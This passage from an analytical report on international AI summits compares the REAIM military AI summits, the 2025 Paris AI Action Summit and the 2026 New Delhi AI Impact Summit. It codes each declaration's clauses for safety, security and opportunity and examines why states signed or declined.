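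The programme had three plenary themes and 47 smaller sessions, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs report *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Participants discussed how AI might affect conflict and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, how armed forces could use it responsibly, and how governments should regulate it in future. All three themes count as security, and the first two also count as safety because they concern the risks of AI systems. South Korean companies also demonstrated military AI and promoted their products to visitors in the hotel lobby, which counts as opportunity.

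Sixty-one states endorsed the final text, the "Blueprint for Action". Just Security reports that its 20 actions fall into three areas that match the plenary themes. The states agreed that people remain accountable for what AI systems do in war and that "appropriate human involvement" must continue in their development and use. In the most disputed clause, quoted in AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), they called for human control over all actions "concerning nuclear weapons employment". About 30 of the states present, including China, did not endorse the text (DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024)). According to Just Security, the nuclear clause was China's main reason.

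Spain hosted the next summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, and Kenya is due to host another in April 2027.

| Summit | Final text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

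The entries for the United States and China come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. A Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China endorsed neither of the earlier texts. But it calls both texts a "blueprint for action", which was the title of only the Seoul text, so it probably treats the two meetings as one.

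In Seoul, 61 of 96 countries (64%) endorsed the summit's text, compared with 35 of 85 (41%) on the day in A Coruña. The current list of endorsements in the *A Coruña Declaration*, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, raises A Coruña's share to 53%. India, which held a civil summit two weeks after A Coruña, is not on the list.

The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text, but the other nine countries whose leaders signed the civil declaration in May 2024 did. A change in Washington therefore explains the loss of US support better than anything the Spanish hosts did. For the wider fall in support, RSIS points to the summit's delay from 2025 and to worsening US relations with China and Europe. It rejects the idea that a parallel UN process drew states away, because REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored the UN resolutions themselves.

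Softer wording did not prevent the loss of signatories either. In the A Coruña text, REAIM (2026), signatories only "invite" states, companies and others to follow the 21 recommendations, and even respect for international law is phrased as an invitation. The text does not mention nuclear weapons, the subject of China's objection in Seoul, but China still did not endorse it. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. That can be only part of the reason, because the United States had endorsed the clause on nuclear weapons in 2024.

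The A Coruña text also contains safety language that the civil ministers in Seoul did not use. States listed "loss of control or escalation" among the risks of military AI. They warned that progress might outpace methods of checking AI systems. They also mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities, and "even Artificial Superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds them.

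### Why "security" is scarce in the civil texts

The civil meetings exclude military AI mainly through the way they define their scope. GPAI's terms exclude national defence. The Seoul texts of May 2024 have no such rule, but the ministers wrote about managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and the leaders limited their work on safety testing in a similar way. This wording does not cover a targeting system that an army builds for itself. When ministers raised chemical and biological weapons, they wrote about non-state actors, not their own armed forces.

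The word "security" appears six times in the ministers' statement, but never in reference to defence. Four times it is paired with "safety", once it is part of the name of the UN Security Council, and once it refers to food and energy. Less than four months later, South Korea welcomed 96 countries to discuss the military side of AI, so the civil texts of 2024 alone may understate governments' interest in it. South Korea's foreign ministry cited the civil and military summits together as the basis of the country's leadership on AI.

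If the word "security" appears less often from one civil declaration to the next, that is thus weak evidence that governments are losing interest in the subject, since they may be discussing it elsewhere. The shrinking list of endorsers at the military summits is more direct evidence, but of less willingness to sign a common text and not necessarily of less interest, since 85 states still attended the A Coruña summit.

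## The AI Action Summit in Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit in the series, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, compared with about 150 people at Bletchley Park. India co-chaired the summit, joined all five working groups and helped lead the one on global governance.

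### Safety as part of one track

The organisers divided the preparations into five tracks, each under a French envoy, and described them in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The last column below applies the coding rules to those descriptions.

| Track | Envoy | Main aims | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared data, open models and training; less control by a few companies | Opportunity |
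| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Productivity and wellbeing; better measurement of AI's effects on jobs | Opportunity |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption, infrastructure, copyright, more languages | Opportunity |
| Trusted AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety, security, reliable information, ethics | Safety, security |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Less overlap between initiatives, and more countries in them | None |

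Safety had been the main subject at Bletchley and one of three goals in Seoul. In Paris it shared a track with disinformation and discrimination, much as it had come under "Trust in AI" at AI for Good in 2018. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust", and said trust was a condition for achieving AI in the public interest. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, argued similarly in a UK government press release, calling safety a foundation for "building trust and fostering adoption".

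The plans for the Trusted AI track were still substantial. More than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and some 30 companies took part in its discussions. The organisers promised work on cybersecurity and on "serious risks" from malicious use, and said the summit would take stock of companies' voluntary safety commitments. They did not mention loss of human control, which had its own roundtable at Bletchley.

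### Why the organisers widened the subject

The French organisers presented the broader agenda as the next step in the series. Work on a scientific consensus had started at Bletchley, they wrote, so it was time to develop common standards and technical tools that everyone could use. They also thought that too few countries had a say. By their count, only seven countries took part in the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) quotes the Élysée, the French president's office, as saying it did not want "just a conversation between the US and China".

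The organisers' other reasons concerned problems that had received little attention at Bletchley. They warned that a few private companies were coming to control AI and that the industry's energy use was on an "untenable trajectory", citing forecasts that the industry would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, had called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2024 that the French AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired, described existential risks (threats to human survival) as hypothetical.

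France had commercial motives too. Four pages of the press kit promote the country as an AI power, including one on how well its cheap nuclear electricity suits data centres, while the Trusted AI track has one page. Carnegie had warned that France would need to convince others that it was not just protecting its own AI companies. Less dependence on American suppliers could help poorer countries as well as French developers such as Mistral AI, so France's public reasons are hard to separate from its commercial ones.

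### The main hall and the side events

The main events took place in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall, with a forum on 10 February and a leaders' plenary on 11 February. Bouverot told the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" (China Daily, *AI action summit opens in Paris*, 2025). Banners in the hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

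Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the keynote, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Sundar Pichai of Google and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI urged faster progress. "The biggest risk could be missing out," Pichai said in a speech quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Macron promoted French electricity with the slogan "plug baby, plug", and France announced €109 billion of investment.

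At the plenary, Narendra Modi called for global efforts to set standards that "address risks and build trust" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). US Vice President JD Vance, who spoke next, said he had come to talk not about AI safety but about "AI opportunity" (TVC News). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then announced a €200 billion investment plan, of which companies had already pledged €150 billion. Macron closed by promising to cut red tape, but said some regulation was necessary because people would reject AI they could not trust.

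Most of the discussion of frontier safety took place elsewhere. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks that participants hastily organised in hotels around Paris. On the second day, Yoshua Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report at a conference run by the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), with Microsoft among its partners. CSIS reports that Bengio seemed to be at every side event, some of which dealt with loss of human control. No company that had signed the Seoul safety commitments presented its framework on the summit's stage.

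The official programme included some security content. Alongside the plenary, the organisers scheduled a half-day exercise for 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts to practise managing a crisis involving AI systems.

### The statement, clause by clause

The final text is the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. Counted by the same rules as the earlier declarations, it has 27 clauses.

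| Subject | Verb | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a major shift for societies | Plain assertion | None |
| Actions for the public interest and against digital divides | Have identified, launched | Opportunity |
| Science, open models and policy standards | Grounded in | Opportunity |
| A diverse AI ecosystem | Has highlighted | None |
| An inclusive approach to safe, secure AI | Has laid | Safety, security |
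| Help for developing countries | Stressing | Opportunity |
| Existing international initiatives | Acknowledging | None |
| Access to AI | Have affirmed | Opportunity |
| Open, ethical, safe and secure AI | Have affirmed | Safety, security |
| Innovation without market concentration | Have affirmed | Opportunity |
| Work and growth | Have affirmed | Opportunity |
| Sustainability | Have affirmed | None |
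| International cooperation | Have affirmed | None |
| A public interest AI platform | Have launched | Opportunity |
| The platform's support for shared tools and skills | Will | Opportunity |
| Energy, including investment in sustainable systems | Have discussed | Opportunity |
| Knowledge of AI's effects on jobs | Recognize the need | Opportunity |
| Dialogue on governance | Recognize the need | None |
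| Global reflection on safety, innovation and rights | Underline the need | Safety, opportunity |
| Work in other forums | Take notes of | None |
| A UN dialogue and scientific panel | Reaffirmed commitment | None |
| Trust and safety as a condition for benefits | Plain assertion | Safety, opportunity |
| The Bletchley and Seoul summits | Commend | Safety |
| Voluntary commitments made there | Note | Safety |
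| Risks to information integrity | Will keep addressing | Safety |
| Transparency | Will continue | None |
| Future meetings | Look forward to | None |

Seven clauses (26%) concern safety, 12 (44%) opportunity and two (7%) security. Safety was a concern of 73% of the clauses at Bletchley and 52% in the Seoul leaders' declaration, while opportunity was a concern of 36% and 38%. Opportunity therefore gained much less than safety lost. A stricter coder would not count the clauses on open models and energy as opportunity, which would lower its share to 37%, about the same as at Bletchley and Seoul.

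Only the clause on information integrity, which is about problems such as disinformation, names a harm that AI might do. Two of the safety clauses and both security clauses count as such only because they contain the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

The most concrete result is the public interest platform, which is meant to support data, open models, computing power and training. Nine countries founded it, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, and the other signatories did not promise to join. The statement otherwise mentions open models only in passing and does not repeat the Bletchley warning that developers cannot withdraw them.

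The signatories did little more than study the problems they added to the agenda. They recognised a need for more knowledge about AI and work, and proposed a network of observatories. They also welcomed an observatory on AI and energy, with the International Energy Agency. They mentioned market concentration in half of one bullet point and proposed no action on it.

In the Paris statement, the signatories only "note" earlier safety commitments. This is the weakest of the verbs used in the declarations, but the leaders in Seoul had also used it for the companies' promises. The clearer loss since Seoul is that the Paris statement does not mention the ministers' plan to define thresholds for severe risk.

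The signatories never used "commit" as a verb. They used "we will" only once, to promise to continue existing work on information integrity and transparency. Many of the other verbs are in the past tense, as in a report of the meeting, but the drafters wrote "We have discussed" before any discussion in Paris took place.

### When the text was settled

The European Commission needed approval from EU governments before it could endorse the statement. It showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted the "final version" on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The Council recorded that all of them had approved it by 19:09 on 6 February. Italy added that it knew too little about the public interest platform to decide whether to join.

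The Council of the EU circulated the text again on 7 February with a "minor update in the title". In one sentence of that copy, signatories say they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which the final statement replaces with a sentence in which they "take notes of" discussions in other forums. The only other changes are to the number of countries and the addition of two footnotes, one of which names the platform's founders.

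The sentence about taking notes had already appeared in the draft dated 30 January, which Transformer published before the summit, so the drafters had replaced it and then restored it. Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, who chaired the governance group, described the group's mapping work separately in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which may have made the replacement sentence unnecessary.

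The speeches of 10 and 11 February, including Vance's, therefore cannot have shaped the statement, though American officials could have influenced it in private beforehand. Drafts were already circulating when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model the same month. Only the earlier drafts could show whether either event changed the wording.

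The Élysée's first list of signatories has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, so it also has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée also listed the UN, the OECD and several private organisations, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Press reports of 60 or 61 "countries" probably included some of these other bodies.

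### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

Downing Street said it agreed with much of the statement but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the "harder questions" of national security. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and denied that its decision not to sign had anything to do with the United States.

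British ministers repeated this explanation for months without identifying a sentence they opposed. On the day, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, spoke of "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025). In a written answer in March, Clark said Britain had tried to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security. Lord Vallance and, in July, Twycross (2025) repeated the original reasons to Parliament. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

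The complaint about governance is fair, since the signatories mostly acknowledged existing forums and reaffirmed plans already made at the UN. The complaint about national security is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain endorsed, does not use the phrase "national security" either. It does, however, cover cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Commentators inferred opposite motives from Britain's refusal to sign. In *Expert Comment*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green interpreted it as alignment with Washington and a preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's. Campos and Touzet thought Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley. In an assessment published by eTrade for all, Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, also suspected that Britain was uneasy about the neglect of safety. The official explanation is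 vague enough to fit all of these motives. However, Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce, so it had not simply adopted Washington's reported objections.

The evidence about those American objections comes mainly from the press. The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that the United States had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, both of which are words in the statement's title. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites an earlier Times report that Washington did not want any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text refers to the environment and the UN but not to existential risk. The French organisers had little wish to include existential risk anyway, so its absence is poor evidence of American influence.

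Vance's speech only partly explains why the United States refused to sign the declaration, though it is often taken as the explanation. He set out American policy, attacking "excessive regulation", European internet laws and ideological bias in AI, and warning against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The signatories, however, did not call for any new regulation.

### Lost purpose or useful correction?

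Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the summit series was clearly meant to improve the science of frontier risk, give companies a place to present and strengthen their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on dangers that cross borders. He writes that in Paris, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the statement.

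The main facts behind this criticism are accurate. The companies did not present their safety frameworks on the main stage, governments did not follow up the work on thresholds, and several accounts agree that the organisers kept the science report out of the main hall. But "excised" is too strong, because the summit had a Trusted AI track and Modi spoke about risk. The scientific work also continued, and the report, which had more than 100 contributors, came out shortly before the summit. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* describes the Paris text as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

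Ó hÉigeartaigh also writes that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are not on the Paris list, but their absence does not prove that they refused.

Diplo called the summit a success because it had moved the debate from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good. Paris did give energy, work and market concentration more attention than Bletchley had, but Diplo's reading of the statement is less reliable. It treats the verb "noted" as a sign of how much priority safety had lost, without mentioning that the Seoul leaders had used it too, or that the Paris signatories "commend" both earlier summits in the same sentence. It reports a "strong call" to avoid market concentration, but the statement gives the subject half a bullet point. It also says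 the emphasis changed from "safety" at the earlier summits to "innovation" in Paris, but the Paris statement contains "safety" four times and "innovation" three times.

Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift in focus from existential threats to sustainability, human rights and work. But they too thought the summit had missed an opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They describe Bletchley too narrowly, since its declaration also covers human rights, bias and privacy. They also credit the Paris statement with stressing environmental responsibility when AI's growth conflicts with sustainability, but its signatories did not discuss such a conflict.

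Counting clauses cannot settle which risks deserve most attention. But to correct the balance at Paris, governments would have had to do more about the nearer problems, and on jobs and energy they mainly offered observatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that discussion of current harms had also been "notably muted".

The critics did not all want the next summit to return to Bletchley's agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that combining extreme risks with economic growth and inclusion would produce weak results on all of them, and preferred a separate process for frontier safety. Campos and Touzet suggested two tracks within the summits, one for frontier AI and one for its opportunities. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end, but the Élysée had already announced that India would host the next one.

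## The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one alone from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country. The organisers wanted to talk less about building frontier models safely and more about getting useful AI to farmers, patients, pupils and public officials.

### Three Sutras and seven Chakras

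The Indian government built the summit around three guiding principles, or "Sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working groups, or "Chakras". More than 100 countries joined the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing. India chaired all seven, with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

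| Working group | Official aim | Codes | Heading in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and fair transitions for workers | Opportunity | Human Capital |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that serves diverse communities | Opportunity | Access for Social Empowerment |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability, shared safeguards for innovation | Safety, opportunity | Secure and Trusted AI |
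| Science | Faster research and more collaboration | Opportunity | Science |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and helps with climate change | Opportunity | Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the means of building AI | Opportunity | Democratizing AI Resources |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | Productivity and development | Opportunity | Economic Growth and Social Good |

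All seven groups count as opportunity, although a strict coder might leave out the skills group. Only one also counts as safety, and none counts as security. In the declaration, governments kept most of the groups' titles but changed "inclusion" to "access" and "safe" to "secure".

### Who came and who was heard

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000, several hundred times as many people as in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000. Neither source explains its figure, and one may count people once for each day they attended. Twenty-two heads of state or government took part, and more than 300 exhibitors filled ten themed pavilions. Brookings described the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

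The large attendance was deliberate. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the government had opened the doors to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. But the organisers closed the venue to the public on 19 February, the day of the leaders' plenary and the chief executives' roundtable.

Nadesalingam estimates in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that about 150 academics attended and that many hundreds of people from industry dominated the prominent platforms, but gives no source for the numbers. The programme did include a research symposium on 18 February. Nadesalingam also objects that Modi held a roundtable with chief executives but none with university researchers, which is easier to verify. In *India AI Summit*, the Indian think tank CPPR makes a similar complaint about civil society and labour leaders.

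On 6 February, Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), slides for a meeting of civil society groups, warned that these groups had no formal way to take part and that nobody had explained how their views would affect the declaration. The declaration's text was almost final four days later.

As in Paris, much of the discussion of frontier safety took place at side events. AI Safety Connect, which brings together people who work on the subject, held three events during the summit, according to The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*. Alanoca and Okolo think such events are becoming regular meeting places for people the main agenda leaves out.

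### How "safe" became "secure"

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the group on Safe and Trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Its members were governments and international organisations, not companies. In the interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran said the three chairs had agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle AI adoption. He said they discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about substance.

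The group itself was willing to use the word "safety". When it met to prepare for the summit, IIT Madras described the group's aim as building "trustworthiness, reliability and safety" into AI systems. Data Privacy Brasil called the group's main product the "AI Safety Commons" in its slides of 6 February. The draft that reached Brussels on 10 February used the name "Trusted AI Commons", under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The slides may have lagged behind the negotiations, so the name could have changed before 6 February.

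India had no obvious reason to want less emphasis on safety. Its government was setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute under a domestic programme with a "Safe and Trusted" pillar. At the summit's opening, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "human safety and dignity" to be at the heart of AI (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026).

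The change more likely came from the United States. It had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025, and before the Paris summit it had reportedly objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". Neither word appears in the New Delhi declaration, although India used both freely in its briefing. In *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), the consultancy DGA Group also noted the loss of "inclusivity" and the renaming of the Commons, and took them as signs of unresolved disagreement.

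This evidence is circumstantial. Brookings points out that American officials still use "safe" in guidance to federal agencies. Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute.

Singh and colleagues think India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security. This is doubtful, because cybersecurity was already one of the main concerns at Bletchley and the New Delhi signatories did not name any threats.

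The renamed Commons still has much to do with safety. CPPR describes it as a shared collection of tools for testing and auditing AI systems, reducing bias and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). India will host a small secretariat. Ravindran said governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop tools, so at first it will only collect and publicise other people's work.

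The group also wrote a guidance note that lists what a national AI policy should cover, from regulation to computing power. Ravindran thought almost none of its supporters would have backed a more prescriptive document.

### The declaration, clause by clause

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 28 clauses. In the table below, they are coded by the same rules as the earlier declarations.

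| Subject | Verb | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI's benefits | Believe | Opportunity |
| AI as a turning point | Plain assertion | None |
| Cooperation on the seven Chakras | Calls for | Opportunity |
| How AI could serve humanity | Will work to foster shared understanding | None |
| Digital infrastructure and connectivity | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Affordable access to AI resources | Recognize the importance | Opportunity |
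| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note | Opportunity |
| Adoption as a driver of development | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Open-source applications | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Take note | Opportunity |
| Secure, trustworthy and robust AI | Plain assertion | Opportunity, security |
| Security in AI systems, voluntary measures, policies that enable innovation | Recognize the importance | Opportunity, security |
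| Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note | Recognize | None |
| Research infrastructure | Recognize | Opportunity |
| Scientific collaboration | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Network of AI for Science institutions | Take note | Opportunity |
| AI's potential to uplift society | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Collaboration on adoption | Recognize the importance | Opportunity |
| Platform for sharing good practice | Take note | Opportunity |
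| Skills and training | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Reskilling principles and workforce playbook | Take note | Opportunity |
| Energy-efficient AI | Underscore the importance | None |
| Affordable AI systems | Plain assertion | Opportunity |
| Principles on resilient and efficient AI | Recognize | None |
| Playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Take note | None |
| The summit's contribution to cooperation | Acknowledge | Opportunity |
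| Realising AI's benefits | Remain committed | Opportunity |
| Future cooperation | Look forward | None |

Twenty-one of the 28 New Delhi clauses (75%) concern opportunity, two (7%) security and none safety. In Paris, 44% concerned opportunity and 26% safety. Nine of the New Delhi clauses are only statements about AI, such as that it "holds the potential to uplift all sections of society". Without them, 68% would concern opportunity, still well above the Paris figure.

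The GPAI declaration that ministers adopted in New Delhi in December 2023 had four safety clauses, so India's role as host cannot by itself explain the absence of safety in 2026.

Signatories mention ten products of the working groups. They take note of seven and "recognize" three, including the two closest to safety, the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note. This wording is slightly more approving than that used for the growth initiatives, although "recognize the development of" may mean little more than "know about". Signatories describe eight of the ten products as voluntary. The other two are playbooks, which are clearly not binding either.

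Far fewer governments endorsed these products than endorsed the declaration. According to CPPR, 22 countries and UNICEF backed the Trusted AI Commons, including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil but not the United States. Twenty-four countries backed the principles on reskilling. CPPR counts 22 backers for the charter on access to AI resources, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations. The wording "take note" and "recognize" let about 90 signatories endorse the declaration even though most of them had not joined these projects.

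Some accounts of the declaration include things that are not in it. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists health care, ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's aims, and Singh and colleagues call its approach to governance "inclusive, and ethical". The declaration uses none of these terms, and the descriptions fit the summit's publicity better.

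### What the Brussels draft can and cannot show

Negotiators had settled the wording by 10 February, when the Council of the EU circulated the draft. Later changes were corrections, such as replacing "work to fostering" with "work to foster".

India delayed releasing the declaration to gather as many endorsements as possible, The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* reported. The EU was still considering a draft on 20 February, according to MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026). Vaishnaw had expected at least 70 signatories, according to TIME.

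The Brussels draft was already a revision, so it does not show what negotiators had removed. An earlier version may or may not have contained "safety", "inclusive" or a list of risks. DGA Group reported that the Commons had changed its name and that the EU supported only some provisions. These details hint at what was being negotiated, but DGA Group did not report who asked for what.

### Why the counts of endorsers differ

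The 88 endorsers India announced on 21 February were 86 countries and two organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list of 89 from the Embassy of India, Belgrade includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two announcements.

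The foreign ministry's list now also includes Colombia and has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. One essay in Singh and colleagues' collection mistakenly gives 92 countries in addition to the two organisations. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

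### Why Washington, London and Beijing all endorsed it

The list includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. These opposing governments could agree to the declaration because it required almost nothing of them.

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that Washington could still endorse the declaration because its frameworks are voluntary and non-binding. The text also avoids nearly everything the Americans had reportedly disliked about the Paris statement. It does not mention the UN or existential risk, and it covers the environment only through AI's demands on energy and natural resources.

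The United States also had a commercial interest in a declaration that favoured wide adoption, since Kratsios was offering other countries American chips and models as a route to "strategic autonomy". On 20 February the United States and India signed a bilateral statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The same day India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, as The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* reports. These agreements would have made it awkward for the United States to refuse to endorse India's declaration that week.

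Britain's decision to endorse the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its complaints about the Paris statement, since the declaration has even less on global governance and national security, with only a reference to "potential security aspects". The heading "Secure and Trusted AI" may have made endorsement easier, and so may the American endorsement, since a refusal would have left Britain as the only G7 member outside. Or the explanation Britain gave in Paris may have been incomplete.

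China had clear reasons to support the New Delhi text. At Bletchley its delegation had asked for developing countries to have more say in AI governance, and in New Delhi governments promised to respect national sovereignty and stressed access to AI. They proposed no limits on developers and no testing by foreign governments.

### What companies promised and what they planned to spend

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to two things:

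1. Publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. Improve the testing of their systems in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process. Ravindran said two companies had declined to sign but did not name them.

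Nolan's article calls these "safety commitments", but the first counts as opportunity under the coding rules. The second could also help safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. However, its stated purpose is to make AI work well for more people. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

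Ravindran would count the first commitment as safety, on the grounds that AI is not ready to act alone, so replacing workers with it is dangerous. Under this wider definition, the summit had much more to do with safety than the coding suggests.

Stuart Russell, who had warned about badly stated purposes in Geneva in 2017, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that the risks had not made it into the official outcome.

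Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in India over two years, and CPPR puts the total announced at $250 billion. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Those two pledges alone exceed the minister's figure, but they run far beyond two years, so the totals probably combine pledges covering different periods. Some of the investment was not new. Singh and colleagues list Google's $15 billion centre in Visakhapatnam among the summit's investments, but the government's briefing had already mentioned it on 8 February.

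The spending is also hard to reconcile with the summit's "Planet" theme. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of the centres are in cities already short of water. India's rules on data centre efficiency are only advisory.

### Did growth displace safety?

Before the summit opened, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a "safety" summit had been diluted over time. After the summit, critics called the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

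Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration" and related matters. That figure does not settle the dispute because it includes access, which counts as opportunity here, so the share for safety alone could be small. The introduction to the interview leaves out "access", which makes the claim sound stronger.

Ravindran's better argument was that where AI could improve basic health care and schooling for hundreds of millions of people, discussions of it should not open with a tiny chance of extinction, and that governments should encourage its use and work out the necessary safeguards as it spreads.

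*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. The paper uses "global majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. These countries often have to adopt systems that foreign companies trained on foreign data, and they have little influence over the rules for AI. A summit that dealt only with frontier models would not address most of these problems.

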